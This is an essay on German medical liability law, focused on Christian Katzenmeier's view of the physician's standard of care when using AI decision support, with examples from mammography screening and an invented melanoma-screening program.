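# Christian Katzenmeier on physicians' standard of care when using AI decision support

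## Katzenmeier and the German standard of medical care

Christian Katzenmeier is a German legal scholar who works on medical law and liability. Since 2019 he has written on who is liable when a physician uses artificial intelligence (AI) in treating a patient and the treatment causes harm. Germany has no special liability rules for medical AI, so the general rules apply. The central rule, which long predates medical AI, is that a physician must treat a patient as a competent specialist in the field would. Katzenmeier largely applies this rule to the use of AI.

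Katzenmeier heads the Institute for Medical Law at the University of Cologne and edits the journal *Medizinrecht* (MedR). Universität Göttingen's profile, *Prof. Dr. iur. Christian Katzenmeier*, also lists insurance law and civil procedure among his subjects, and both show in his work, which keeps returning to who must prove what and who pays. He co-writes a standard treatise on the law of the medical profession, Laufs, Katzenmeier and Lipp's *Arztrecht* (2021), whose eighth edition is 640 pages long. Before he turned to AI liability, he had also worked on the standard of care. He co-wrote the article *Medizin und Standard* (Frahm, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) with eight others, and he edited a volume with Jansen and Woopen in which a Cologne expert group compared what "medical standard" means in medicine, ethics, economics, liability law and social law. The meaning differs between these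 fields, and the one from liability law applies when a patient sues a physician.

Three of his texts deal with AI. *Big Data, E-Health, M-Health, KI und Robotik in der Medizin* (Medizinrecht, 2019) surveys digital medicine as a whole, including liability. *KI in der Medizin – Haftungsfragen* (Medizinrecht, 2021) focuses on liability and covers problems of proof and insurance in more depth. The 2024 chapter *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* ("The liability framework for the digitalisation of health care") shortens and updates the 2021 article. The chapter is the best starting point for readers without a law library, because the publisher Duncker & Humblot offers it free under a Creative Commons licence, while the two articles are in a subscription journal.

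Katzenmeier writes for lawyers who already know the standard of care, so the chapter does not explain it. He cites the statutory provision that contains it in a single footnote.

### The specialist standard

Since 2013, sections 630a to 630h of the German Civil Code (BGB) have governed the treatment contract, which is the contract between a patient and a physician or hospital. Under section 630a(2), treatment must follow the generally recognised professional standards at the time of treatment, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The duty predates this provision. According to the practitioners' handbook *Münchener Anwaltshandbuch Medizinrecht*, the current medical standard determines what physicians must do or leave undone in a given situation, and the statute now codifies this rule.

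For physicians this means the specialist standard (*Facharztstandard*), which describes the quality of the care, not whether the physician is certified as a specialist. A trainee alone on a night shift owes the patient the same specialist-level care as the head of department would, and the hospital must make sure that someone can provide it.

Lawyers usually define the standard by scientific knowledge, clinical experience and acceptance within the profession. Schön's (2025) Heidelberg thesis on criminal law, *Medizinischer Standard und digitale Transformation im Arztstrafrecht*, examines how data-driven medicine might change each of these. All three are required because they can conflict. A method with striking trial results is not standard while hardly anyone has used it on ordinary patients. Nor is a long-used method that research has discredited, and a technique that works well in one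 clinic still needs recognition from the rest of the field.

Buchner quotes a ruling published in 1995 in which the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, told judges to establish the professional standard with the help of a medical expert and never from legal judgment alone. The standard is therefore legally binding, but the medical profession determines its content. This is harder when the profession is divided, the problem named in the title of Buchner and Schmacke (2010), *Standardfestlegung unter Dissens* ("Setting the standard amid dissent").

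In practice, patient and physician have little room to contract for less than the medical standard, although the closing words of section 630a(2) suggest that they may. Ahmadi's *Ärztlicher Behandlungsfehler trotz Verlangens eines aufgeklärten Patienten nach Außerachtlassung des medizinischen Standards?* discusses a 2016 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against a dentist who had restored a patient's front teeth before finishing the splint therapy that the patient's jaw disorder required. The court held the dentist liable even though the patient was informed and had asked for the early restoration.

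It is less clear whether a shortage of money can lower the standard. In his essay *Kostendruck und Standard medizinischer Versorgung*, Katzenmeier quotes Gerda Müller, who presided over the BGH senate responsible for medical liability, as saying that her court had not yet had occasion to say whether genuine pressure to save money could limit physicians' duties. The question matters in practice for expensive new equipment.

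Liability for breaching the standard requires fault, which means intent or negligence. Under section 276 BGB, a person who fails to take the care that the situation requires is negligent. The test is objective. A court compares the physician's conduct with what the profession expects of a specialist, so fatigue, inexperience or having done their personal best does not excuse the physician. Katzenmeier accepts this but notes that even an objective charge of negligence still has a subjective component, which matters for proposals to attribute a machine's mistake to its user.

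Section 630a(2) refers to the standards existing at the time of treatment, so the court has to compare the physician with a competent specialist who had the findings and knowledge available then. Research published later cannot make careful treatment negligent. Nor can a physician defend an outdated method because it was correct when they were in medical school.

Timing is also why clinical guidelines do not settle the matter. Germany's medical societies publish them through an umbrella body, the AWMF, and grade them by how they were developed, from S1 (an informal expert consensus) to S3 (a systematic review of the evidence combined with a structured consensus). In *Leitlinien und Multimorbidität*, Katzenmeier counted 751 guidelines in June 2014, of which 439 were S1 and only 132 were S3. He argues that uniform grading criteria do not guarantee that a particular guideline represents the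 standard at the time of treatment. Guidelines are therefore at most evidence of the standard. A physician who departed from one may have to explain why, and a physician who followed one may still have committed an error if it was out of date or did not fit the patient. Schön organizes her discussion of guidelines around much the same reservations about their fit to the individual case, their currency and their quality.

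This standard leaves physicians considerable discretion. Often several accepted treatments exist, and the physician and patient choose between them. Katzenmeier has long defended this discretion, writing in a 2009 piece for physicians that legal rules cannot replace the physician's conscientious decision in the individual case, that too much law does harm, and that law should confine itself to a kind of "border control". On this view, a court checks whether a decision, made with or without AI, stayed within the limits a competent specialist would respect, not whether it was the best possible one.

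A physician can miss a fracture without making a treatment error (*Behandlungsfehler*), which the legal publisher Haufe, in *Behandlungsfehler*, defines as treatment that is not careful, not professionally correct or not timely. Suppose a woman falls on her hand and goes to an emergency department. The physician examines her wrist, orders the right X-ray and reads it carefully, but no break is visible, as sometimes happens on early images of the small bones of the wrist. The physician splints the wrist as a precaution and tells her to return for a second image. The bone was broken after all, and it heals badly. The diagnosis was wrong, but there was no treatment error, because a competent specialist would have done the same. It would have been a treatment error to overlook a break that was plain on the first image, or to order no image at all when the wrist was tender in the typical place.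 The error can also lie in the organisation, for instance if the image was sound but nobody read it until the following week.

The woman must also show that the error injured her, which may be difficult because her bone might have healed badly even with prompt treatment.

### One standard for contract and tort

A German patient can usually sue both for breach of the treatment contract and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Under section 823(1) BGB, anyone who unlawfully and culpably injures another person's body or health is liable in tort. Tort matters because the contract does not cover every patient or every physician. An unconscious emergency patient may have made no contract, and a patient in a public hospital normally has a contract with the hospital but not with the employed physician who read the X-ray.

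The BGH has ruled out different standards of care in contract and tort, so the same reading of an image cannot be careful under one and careless under the other. In a written statement for the health committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, Katzenmeier (2026) quotes the court's reasoning from a judgment published in 1987. The court reasoned that the physician's duties in contract and tort protect the patient's health in the same way and have the same content. It held that the ground of liability must therefore have the same boundaries in both, since any distinction would lead to "untenable results". That ground is an actual injury to the patient. A breach of duty that did no harm is not enough, nor is the mere creation of a danger, and the court must be convinced of the injury to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt.

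In the 2024 chapter, Katzenmeier briefly applies this to AI. Tort lawyers speak of *Verkehrspflichten*, duties not to endanger others more than is unavoidable. In medical liability, he writes, these coincide almost entirely with the contractual duties to treat and to inform, so using an AI system carefully enough to satisfy the contract also satisfies tort law. Contract and tort still differ in how they hold people liable for their helpers, which also matters when the helper is a machine, but they don't differ in what the physician personally owes the patient.

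### Decision support and autonomous systems

Physicians have made the decisions so far, but whether they continue to do so depends on the system. A decision-support system suggests a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a therapy, and a physician decides what to do with the suggestion. Image analysis in radiology is the familiar example, and *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025), a statement from the Bundesärztekammer (German Medical Association), says this use attracts much public attention. Katzenmeier calls a system autonomous if its user barely influences its particular decisions. He describes this as a minimal, technical notion of autonomy, unrelated to personhood or free will.

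His earlier definition of AI already leaned towards autonomous systems. According to Ritter (2025), in *KI im Krankenhaus*, a talk for Berlin's hospital association, the 2021 article describes AI as self-learning software that independently makes complex selections from large amounts of data and carries them out through software-controlled machines. A program that only marks a suspicious shadow on a scan meets the first part of this definition, but it doesn't act on its selection through a machine.

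Katzenmeier knows that most medical AI is of the modest kind. Hardly any autonomous systems in medicine cause harm directly, he observes, in the way that a self-driving car can. As a rule people carry out what the AI proposes, and people perform the treatment. His examples from surgery point the same way. Robodoc, a computer-assisted surgical robot in use until 2004, was not autonomous, and he classes the da Vinci surgical system as merely automated, at least for now. The exception he cites is STAR, a robot that in 2022 performed a keyhole operation without human help. (The patients were pigs.)

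Katzenmeier thinks the law should clarify liability for autonomous machines now, and he names three features that strain the existing rules. The first is autonomy. When a human has little influence on a particular decision, it is unclear whom to hold responsible for it. He calls this the autonomy risk, and adds that a sufficiently autonomous system might conflict with the rule that reserves medical practice to licensed people. The second is networking. AI systems exchange data with systems that other people control, so an error can enter from outside, and the chain of causes becomes hard to reconstruct. The third is opacity. Finding a badly designed neural network or a gap in the training data takes far more work than finding the fault in a broken instrument, which an expert can often see.

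These reasons do not all depend on autonomy. A program that only advises can be just as networked and opaque as one that acts, and a patient harmed by its advice would have the same trouble finding out where the mistake arose. With decision support, however, a human decision stands between the software and the patient, and a court can measure that decision against the specialist standard as usual. Katzenmeier does not say this explicitly, but it follows from his premises. On this reasoning, the distinction is weakest when a physician confirms hundreds of results a day without looking at the images, because the physician then has formal control over the results but barely influences them.

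Many physicians would like the law to ensure that a human makes the decision. Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues (2026) submitted a motion to the German Medical Assembly, the profession's annual parliament, calling on the legislature to promptly adopt binding rules on AI in health care, including physician supervision.

### Katzenmeier's position since 2024

Katzenmeier discusses the European Union's AI Act as a draft, so the chapter is out of date on that point; the Act came into force in August 2024. There is no sign that he has since changed his mind, but there is little evidence. His March 2026 statement to the Bundestag concerns medical liability in general and does not mention AI. He opposes a proposal to let patients prove causation on a mere balance of probabilities, and defends the principle that the person who suffers a loss bears it unless the law can attribute it to someone else.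 He used the same principle in 2024 to argue against the idea that AI creates a "liability gap".

In 2024 he wanted courts to ease the proof of causation in claims against manufacturers where networked AI obscures what happened. The 2026 statement is about claims against physicians, so the two texts are in slight tension but do not contradict each other. A patient who sues the physician over the same networked system therefore gets no help from the 2024 proposal.

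Newer editions of his reference works may say more. He covers tort in a commentary on the Civil Code, and in the statement he cites its fifth edition, dated 2026, for his general view of liability. A bookseller's page for the 2009 edition of *Arztrecht*, by Laufs, Katzenmeier and Lipp, lists a ninth edition, by Katzenmeier and Lipp, as forthcoming in about June 2026.

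## Deciding whether AI may or must be used

A physician does not breach a duty merely by using a suitable AI system. Katzenmeier derives this from the older law on medical equipment, under which physicians do not guarantee that their machines will work. He cites the medical lawyer Dieter Giesen's remark that a physician is no "technician in a doctor's coat". Physicians and hospitals must, however, use equipment that matches the current state of medical science, have qualified staff service it, train themselves in its use, follow the operating instructions exactly and keep checking that it works. Katzenmeier thinks the unpredictability of AI makes these duties considerably stricter. If these duties are met, a hospital may use even an autonomous system, under both tort and contract law.

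German law still forbids some uses of AI. Jan Eichelberger, a law professor in Hanover, gives an example in his chapter for Ruschemeier and Steinrötter (2024), *Der Einsatz von KI & Robotik in der Medizin*. The statute on medical devices forbids using a device if there is reason to suspect that, even when properly used, it endangers patients more than medical science considers acceptable. He also asks whether handing work to an AI could amount to delegating it to a non-physician, which the law forbids for the core of medical practice. At present it does not, because a physician plans what the system does, supervises it and checks the results. The objection would become serious if a system ever treated patients on its own. Eichelberger suggests certifying such systems so that the law could treat them in part like physicians.

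### Zech's objection and the fault principle

Herbert Zech took a different view in his 2020 expert report for the Deutscher Juristentag, a congress at which German lawyers debate law reform. As Katzenmeier summarises it, Zech treats the system's autonomy as a ground in itself for holding the user liable. This has some appeal because the user benefits from the system and decides when, where and how to use it, while the patient has no say in this and would struggle to find out which manufacturer's component failed.

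Katzenmeier replies that this is incompatible with the fault principle. If an autonomous system makes a mistake that its user could not have recognised, the user has not failed to take the required care and so is not negligent. To find a physician negligent, a court has to identify something that a careful specialist would have done differently. A court could find that a careful specialist would not have used the system, but the system's autonomy alone does not show that.

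Eichelberger reaches the same result by comparing AI with human helpers. Their behaviour is also hard to predict, yet physicians may use them and are not automatically liable for everything a helper does wrong. He also rejects Zech's parallel argument from 2019 about manufacturers, that self-learning systems are defective by design because nobody can fully foresee or control what they do. Eichelberger answers that tort law requires weighing a system's risks against its benefits, not absolute safety. The result may well be that a particular system should stay off the market.

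Katzenmeier's reply seems right as an account of current law. It is weaker as an argument about what the law ought to be, which matters because the congress had asked Zech whether new rules were advisable. Katzenmeier himself notes that treating the use of an autonomous system as a breach would have a practical advantage. The patient would not have to resolve many of the doubtful questions, which would be left to a later dispute between the physician and the manufacturer.

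### When not using AI needs a justification

Katzenmeier addresses the opposite question, whether a physician can be at fault for not using AI, in one sentence of a footnote. He writes that forgoing available AI may need justification if the AI is safer than human action, and cites his own 2019 article and Taupitz (2011), *Medizinische Informationstechnologie, leitliniengerechte Medizin und Haftung des Arztes*.

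This is much less than a duty to use AI. The system has to be available and safer, and even then the physician only needs a reason for doing without it. Katzenmeier gives no examples of good reasons, but possible ones are that the patient refuses, that the hospital has grounds to doubt the system after an update, or that the patient belongs to a group on which nobody has tested it. In his introduction *Maschinelles Lernen und künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin*, the biomedical engineer Olaf Dössel stresses that physicians must not apply a machine-learning program to kinds of patients who were missing from its data and its clinical study.

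The footnote also does not explain what "greater safety than human action" means. It could mean that the AI alone is safer than a physician alone, or that a physician using the AI is safer than one working without it. The second comparison is the relevant one for decision support, since the physician makes the decision in either case. The two comparisons can give different results, because software that outperforms physicians in a test may help them little if they ignore its correct warnings or accept its wrong ones.

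It is also unclear who would have to prove what. The patient normally has to prove a treatment error, and nothing in Katzenmeier's sentence suggests he wants to reverse this. The most natural reading is that a physician who did not use a safer tool should expect the court's medical expert to ask why.

In a chapter in Ruschemeier and Steinrötter on whether patients have a right to treatment with AI, Jonas Botta concludes that the specialist standard does not yet generally require physicians to use it. He cites a 2023 article by Zech and Hünefeld for this, so there is no sign that Zech and Katzenmeier disagree on this point.

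Patients cannot demand AI either. Botta explains that the right of self-determination lets patients accept or refuse the treatment a physician proposes, but does not let them choose a method the physician considers wrong, because the constitution also protects the physician's freedom to practise. Patient and physician can agree by contract to use AI, and if the physician declines, the patient can look for another.

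### From new method to standard

Whether physicians must use AI depends on how established the particular application is in medical practice. German lawyers call a method that the profession does not yet generally accept a *Neulandmethode*, a method on new ground. Physicians may use such methods, since medicine could not progress otherwise, but they must justify the choice. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) requires them to responsibly compare the new method's expected benefits and its foreseeable and suspected drawbacks with standard treatment, taking the patient's welfare into account. The patient's particular circumstances or a better prospect of recovery can outweigh a higher risk, including risk from lack of experience.

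The physician has to repeat this comparison whenever there is reason to. In *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI bei der medizinischen Behandlung*, a talk to the medical association of North Rhine, Eichelberger (2024) concludes that new methods carry heightened duties of care, above all a duty to monitor. If new findings make the method look worse, the physician may have to stop using it. But nobody is obliged to use a new method, so a physician who waits for better evidence is legally safe at this stage.

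Good trial results alone do not make a method standard, so this stage may last some years. Once a system is standard, the physician can choose it as freely as any other accepted method. Even then, Eichelberger notes, physicians owe what is possible and reasonable in the situation, which may be less than the best available care. They need not follow every new treatment concept or buy every new machine.

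A BGH judgment published in 1988 (BGHZ 102, 17) sets two later thresholds. The first is reached when a new method has largely established itself and offers decisive advantages. A physician who doesn't have it may then need to tell the patient that it exists, so that the patient can go elsewhere or, if the condition allows, wait until the local hospital has it too. Treatment by the older method is still correct at this stage.

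Later, the older method alone is no longer enough. According to Botta, this happens when the new method carries less risk or promises better results, medical science essentially no longer disputes it, and a careful physician who keeps up with the field could not responsibly use anything else. The last condition more or less restates the conclusion, so it is hardly a test. In a lawsuit, the medical expert would have to say whether these conditions were met on the day of treatment.

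Cost and availability can delay this point. Botta reads the 1988 judgment as allowing physicians to use existing methods while a new technology is expensive or not yet widespread. This is a narrower exception than allowing them to lower an established standard to save money.

A method that insurers do not pay for will take longer to become normal practice, although reimbursement and the standard of care are separate questions. Statutory health insurance pays for most patients in Germany, and the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides in detail what it covers. Outside hospitals, a new method needs the committee's approval first. In hospitals, physicians may use it unless the committee has prohibited it, although the Federal Social Court has narrowed this to serious illnesses for which no standard therapy is available. Writing in 2023, Botta found no AI-supported method in the committee's directives.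 He expected few approvals soon, because the committee looks for randomised trials and many AI products have none.

Using AI may already be normal in pathology. The Bundesärztekammer wrote in January 2025 that laboratories analyse most tissue samples with molecular methods and AI applications in addition to the usual microscopic examination, and it called this standard. Its statement concerns medical practice, so it does not settle what a court would require. But the law leaves the content of the standard largely to the profession, and a patient's lawyer would certainly quote the statement. For radiology, the statement describes AI that flags possible brain haemorrhages on CT scans so that radiologists look at those scans first, for instance at night. It presents this as useful support but does not call it standard.

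### What the patient must be told

As long as AI is a new method, physicians must tell the patient that it is new. The leading case is the BGH's *Robodoc* decision of 2006 (BGHZ 168, 103), about a computer-assisted robot that milled the thigh bone for artificial hips. The court held that a physician who wants to use a method that is not yet generally established, and whose risks are not fully understood, must tell the patient so and add that unknown risks cannot be ruled out. The patient still lost the case because the physicians had warned of the nerve damage that occurred.

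Robodoc carried out steps that physicians had programmed, so the court did not have to consider machine autonomy. Katzenmeier can still apply the decision to AI because its reasoning depends on the method being new. He connects it with section 630e BGB, which requires physicians to explain matters including the risks, the prospects of success and any real alternatives. He thinks the physician should explain that the method has not been in use for long, that statistics do not yet establish its effectiveness and that it may have unknown risks. The patient can then choose between a conventional treatment with known risks and a new one with promised advantages and some uncertainty.

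Skipping this conversation is risky for the physician even if the treatment itself is careful, because the patient's consent is normally invalid without proper information. German law allows the defence that the patient would have agreed anyway, but Eichelberger doubts that it would help much here, since many patients could plausibly say they would have hesitated to be treated by an autonomous machine. A physician who gave proper warning has still informed the patient adequately if a previously unknown risk later materialises.

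Katzenmeier says that section 630e(2) bars physicians from leaving the explanation to an AI, though he accepts that doing so would save them work. The explanation must be given orally by the treating physician or another person with the training needed to carry out the procedure. Eichelberger adds that an AI is not a "person" in this sense, and that "oral" means a conversation based on trust, in which the patient can ask questions and the physician can check that the patient has understood. Software may still help with preparation, and the Bundesärztekammer reports that chatbots already do. The statute also lets physicians refer to written material in addition to the conversation.

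Katzenmeier leaves open what physicians must tell patients once AI is standard. The method will no longer be new, but the autonomy risk will remain. He would require disclosure so far as that risk matters to the patient's freedom to decide, but does not say when it does. Eichelberger, who is more cautious, agrees that physicians must mention any increased risk from the AI, and advises them for the time being to disclose its use even where it adds no risk. He argues that patients may expect conventional treatment and may distrust machines, and that the model professional code already requires physicians to explain the special features of treatment given entirely by video or telephone.

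His advice is sensible for a system that proposes a diagnosis, but it would be hard to follow for all medical AI. According to the Bundesärztekammer, CT, MRI and X-ray machines already use AI to improve their images, more or less without the user noticing. Katzenmeier's criterion works better here, since few patients would change their decision because an algorithm had reduced the noise in a scan.

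### AI in German mammography screening

Breast-cancer screening offers unusually good evidence about AI in ordinary German practice. Katzenmeier's 2024 chapter does not discuss it, so what follows applies the criteria above and does not report his view.

In 2017, 2.8 million women took part in the German programme. When Dössel described it in 2021, the rules required two experts to examine every image independently of any software. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) tested AI within this system in the PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women aged 50 to 69, 260,739 of them with AI support. Two radiologists still read each examination. The software marked images it rated clearly unsuspicious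 and alerted a radiologist who was about to pass an image it rated highly suspicious.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Per 100,000 women, this means about 100 more cancers found and about 90 fewer women called back. The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The difference in recalls was small enough to be due to chance, but the study did show that AI helped find more cancers without noticeably increasing recalls.

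These results make it easy to defend using the software, but it is harder to say whether they oblige anyone to use it. In PRAIM, radiologists chose when to use the AI instead of women being randomly assigned, so the groups may still differ despite the researchers' adjustments. The study also did not show that fewer women died or were later found to have cancers that screening had missed. Some of the additional cancers found with AI might never have caused harm. Sweden's MASAI trial did randomise women to reading with or without AI, and a German court's expert could also consider it.

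Even very good evidence would establish only the software's benefit. The fact that radiologists at twelve sites chose to use it does not show that the profession as a whole regards reading without it as outdated. A recommendation in an S3 guideline would be much stronger evidence of that. In *Leitlinien und Multimorbidität*, Katzenmeier notes that this is the only class of guideline physicians recognise essentially without reservation. A change in the screening programme's rules would also carry great weight.

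PRAIM alone does not make it a treatment error for a screening unit to work without the software if the unit never bought it and has two qualified radiologists read each image carefully. A unit that has installed the software but leaves it switched off is in a weaker position, because the AI is available and the evidence suggests that radiologists find more cancers with it. This is close to the case in Katzenmeier's footnote, so the unit should have a reason for not using the software. The study makes no difference for a mammogram taken in 2022, because its results did not yet exist.

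PRAIM is no basis for replacing one of the two radiologists with software. Two radiologists read the images in both groups, so its figures cannot show what happens with only one. Dössel raises the possibility of such a replacement and cites a 2021 retrospective study in which one reader with AI did no worse than two readers without it. Where the programme's rules require two human readers, a unit that drops one breaks those rules however well the software performs.

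## Relying on an AI result and departing from it

A radiologist who uses the software still has to decide for each patient whether to accept its result. Katzenmeier gives no rule for that decision. His 2024 chapter covers physicians' duties towards equipment in general, so a rule for individual results has to come from those duties, from general German law and from other authors who discuss such results.

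### What the equipment duties imply for a single result

Katzenmeier carries over equipment duties from older law, including regular servicing. For software, this includes installing updates, an example from *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a collection of texts on AI by the Bundesärztekammer (German Medical Association).

Katzenmeier does not explain why the unpredictability of AI makes these duties stricter, but the reason is that servicing an AI system reveals less about its next result than servicing a conventional device does. An infusion pump that passes its inspection in the morning will most likely deliver the right dose in the afternoon, whereas an image-recognition program can pass every technical check and still misread the next scan because the patient differs from the people in its training data. Training and monitoring have to make up for what servicing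 does not reveal. Eichelberger, in his chapter for Ruschemeier and Steinrötter, also expects stricter duties for AI, but only for the time being, since he bases them on the novelty of the risk.

Even the stricter duties do not require physicians to guarantee that the device works. Eichelberger points out that such a guarantee would make them liable for every malfunction regardless of fault. Katzenmeier sets the limit in his reply to Zech, where he says that a user is not negligent if the system makes a mistake the user could not have recognised.

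That limit protects only physicians who could not have recognised the error. Katzenmeier does not say so, but it follows that a physician has no such defence if a competent specialist would have noticed that something was wrong. Under general law, the test is what that specialist would have noticed with the findings available at the time. Relying on a result is therefore defensible if the system was suitable, the physician used it as intended, and nothing about the patient or the result would have given a careful specialist reason to doubt it.

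Katzenmeier does not say how thoroughly physicians should check a result, which signs should make them suspicious or when they should override the software. He quotes the medical lawyer Dieter Hart, who predicted in 2016 that treatment errors would increasingly become errors in applying programmes of therapy. Hart's prediction is about how liability might change as physicians work together across disciplines and at a distance, so it gives them no test for a single AI result.

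### The plausibility check

The German Medical Association's ethics commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer) holds in *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that physicians must at least check whether an AI recommendation is plausible. The less they can follow how the software reached it, the more carefully they should check. They do not need to understand the algorithms, but they must learn how the system works as far as is possible and reasonable, know its typical sources of error, and bring in a technical expert if their knowledge falls short.

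Like Katzenmeier, the commission holds that a physician is not liable if a certified medical device has a dangerous fault that the physician could not have recognised with due care. One of its examples is a skin-cancer program that performs worse on dark skin, where the physician cannot tell that it does.

The commission's statement is not law, although a court's medical expert may well consult it. It is also not independent confirmation of Katzenmeier's view. Jochen Taupitz chaired the commission, which cites his 2011 article for the plausibility check. Katzenmeier cites the same article on the possible duty to use AI. Volker Lipp, Katzenmeier's co-author on *Arztrecht*, was also a member of the commission. The commission also draws on Mühlböck and Taupitz (2021), in *Haftung für Schäden durch KI in der Medizin*, but for other points, namely the opacity of AI systems and when not using one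 becomes a breach.

The commission does not specify what a plausibility check involves. At a minimum, the physician should confirm that the result belongs to this patient, that the input was usable, that the program is meant for this kind of case, and that the result fits the history, the examination and the other findings. The physician does not have to repeat the software's analysis, and checking an unremarkable result may take very little time.

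German law sets an additional requirement for lung-cancer screening. The Bundesärztekammer points to the ordinance on early detection, under which the physician reads the CT scan first without the detection software and then with it. The physician therefore forms an opinion before seeing the program's result, which guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The ethics commission names this danger but gives no figures on how often it leads physicians to make mistakes. It also warns that physicians who use AI routinely may never acquire the experience they need to correct it.

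Data protection law gives physicians another reason to check AI results carefully. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the commission, using a system that replaces the physician's decision therefore generally requires the patient's explicit consent, but the article does not apply if a physician checks the individual result for plausibility and correctness. Merely clicking "confirm" would hardly count as such a check.

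### When a result needs further tests or must be set aside

The duties above and general law imply four signs that should make a physician depart from a result: contrary symptoms, use outside the approved purpose, poor input data and a known malfunction. Neither Katzenmeier nor the commission lists such signs. The four signs do not all require the same reaction.

If the patient's symptoms contradict the result, the physician should usually investigate further before deciding whether the result is correct. The software may lack information about pain that began yesterday or an illness that runs in the family, and the commission warns that this lack of context can lead to serious mistakes. General law already treats it as an error to omit a test that the symptoms require, and a reassuring result from the software does not remove the need for that test. If the patient cannot wait, the physician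 has to act on the evidence as a whole, which may mean overriding the software at once.

An AI result deserves no weight when the program is used outside its approved purpose, even if the result looks plausible. Katzenmeier holds that physicians must follow the operating instructions, and that duty is enough to rule out relying on the result. If a program is approved only for adults and a physician runs it on a child's scan, the physician has to reach a diagnosis as if the program did not exist. The commission notes that decisions about children require additional data because children are still growing.

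Sometimes the input data are poor because an image is blurred, which the physician can notice and correct by repeating the image. Sometimes the image is good but comes from a scanner or a group of patients unlike those in the training data. The Bundesärztekammer warns that a model's performance does not always carry over to other devices or patients. The physician can only know that a scanner is unsuitable if the manufacturer or the hospital has passed on that information.

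A physician who knows that the system has malfunctioned must stop relying on it until it is fixed. The statutory ban on using suspect devices may also apply. According to the ethics commission, physicians who learn of a malfunction that could seriously endanger life or health must also report it to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM).

### Checking a system that outperforms physicians

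An obvious objection is that a physician has little chance of finding a program's mistakes if the program recognises skin cancer better than dermatologists do and nobody can see how it reaches its results. Overriding it would then do more harm than good on average, and checking its results would be a formality.

The premise is not always true. The ethics commission cites a comparison in which a neural network outperformed dermatologists at judging photographs of skin lesions, especially at recognising harmless ones. It also cites a 2019 review of more than 20,000 studies of AI in image diagnosis, very few of which had tested their results on outside data. But AI has improved a great deal since then, so the answer to the objection should not depend on the software being mediocre.

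A better answer is that the physician has different information. A dermatologist may be worse than the program at classifying a photograph and still know that the mole has started to bleed, or that the photograph shows the wrong mole. Physicians and machines also make different mistakes, as the commission stresses, so a physician who is less accurate overall can sometimes catch the program's error. These points support overriding the program for a specific reason, but not on a hunch.

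The objection has more force where the physician has no information of their own, for instance when a program predicts a disease from a pattern that no human can see. The commission's sliding scale is awkward here because it demands the most care where the physician is least able to assess the result. Since studying an unexplained score for longer doesn't help, the demand makes sense only if it means looking for other evidence, such as a laboratory test. If there is none, and the system was suitable and properly run, Katzenmeier's limit applies and the physician is not at fault for an error that nobody in that position could have recognised.

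Eichelberger starts from the rules on cooperation between physicians. A physician may generally trust a colleague from another specialty to work carefully, unless the colleague is obviously unqualified or makes visible mistakes. If a family doctor refers a patient to a dermatologist who carelessly overlooks a skin cancer, the dermatologist may be liable, but the family doctor is not. Eichelberger calls it an open question whether the same could hold for a family doctor who relies on a specialised app.

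Katzenmeier would not rule out relying on an AI result. Otherwise family doctors would have to prefer a dermatologist to an app for legal reasons, even if the app were better, and patients would lose the benefit. His solution is again certification, which would let the law treat certified systems in part like specialists.

Eichelberger's proposal would allow more reliance on an AI result than the commission's rule does. Its weakness is that a patient can sue a dermatologist but not an app, so one with no claim against the family doctor would have to turn to the manufacturer. Even under the proposal, the family doctor could not ignore a visible mistake and would still have to do some plausibility check.

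### An invented screening program

How far a physician can trust a result also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program examines photographs of moles from 1,000 people, 10 of whom have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The program flags 90% of the people who have melanoma (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
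|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only one in twelve flagged people is ill, although the program is "90% accurate" in both respects. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine someone more closely, but not to start cancer treatment. A physician who dismissed every flag would be right 99 times out of 108 but would miss all nine cancers the program found.

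Only one in 892 people the program clears is ill, so a physician can reasonably rely on that result if nothing else looks suspicious. The result is less reliable for patients with worrying symptoms. If half of 1,000 such patients had melanoma and the program performed just as well, it would clear 500 people, 50 of whom would be ill. One in ten of its all-clear results would then be wrong, so symptoms that contradict the result call for further tests even when the program is good.

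### Four cases

Suppose a dermatologist uses this program. Whether the dermatologist made a treatment error depends on what a careful specialist would have done with the information available at the time, not on whether the dermatologist or the program turned out to be right.

In the first case, the program flags a mole, the dermatologist considers it harmless and leaves it, and it proves to be a melanoma. The dermatologist had good reason to doubt the flag, since eleven out of twelve are false alarms, but a one in twelve chance that it is right is too high to ignore. If the dermatologist examined the mole under magnification, found clear features of a harmless type and arranged a follow-up, the decision may well have met the specialist standard. Dismissing the flag unread because the program raises so many would be an error, a danger the ethics commission calls alert fatigue.

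In the second case, the program wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, although the patient says it has grown and bled. The dermatologist removes it anyway, and the laboratory finds melanoma. Overriding the program was correct, and would have been even if the laboratory had found nothing. Following the program despite the bleeding would have been an error.

If the dermatologist and the AI program both rightly consider a mole suspicious and a biopsy confirms the suspicion, the patient has suffered no harm and has no claim, even if the dermatologist simply copied the program's result. But a dermatologist who routinely does this will eventually copy a wrong result.

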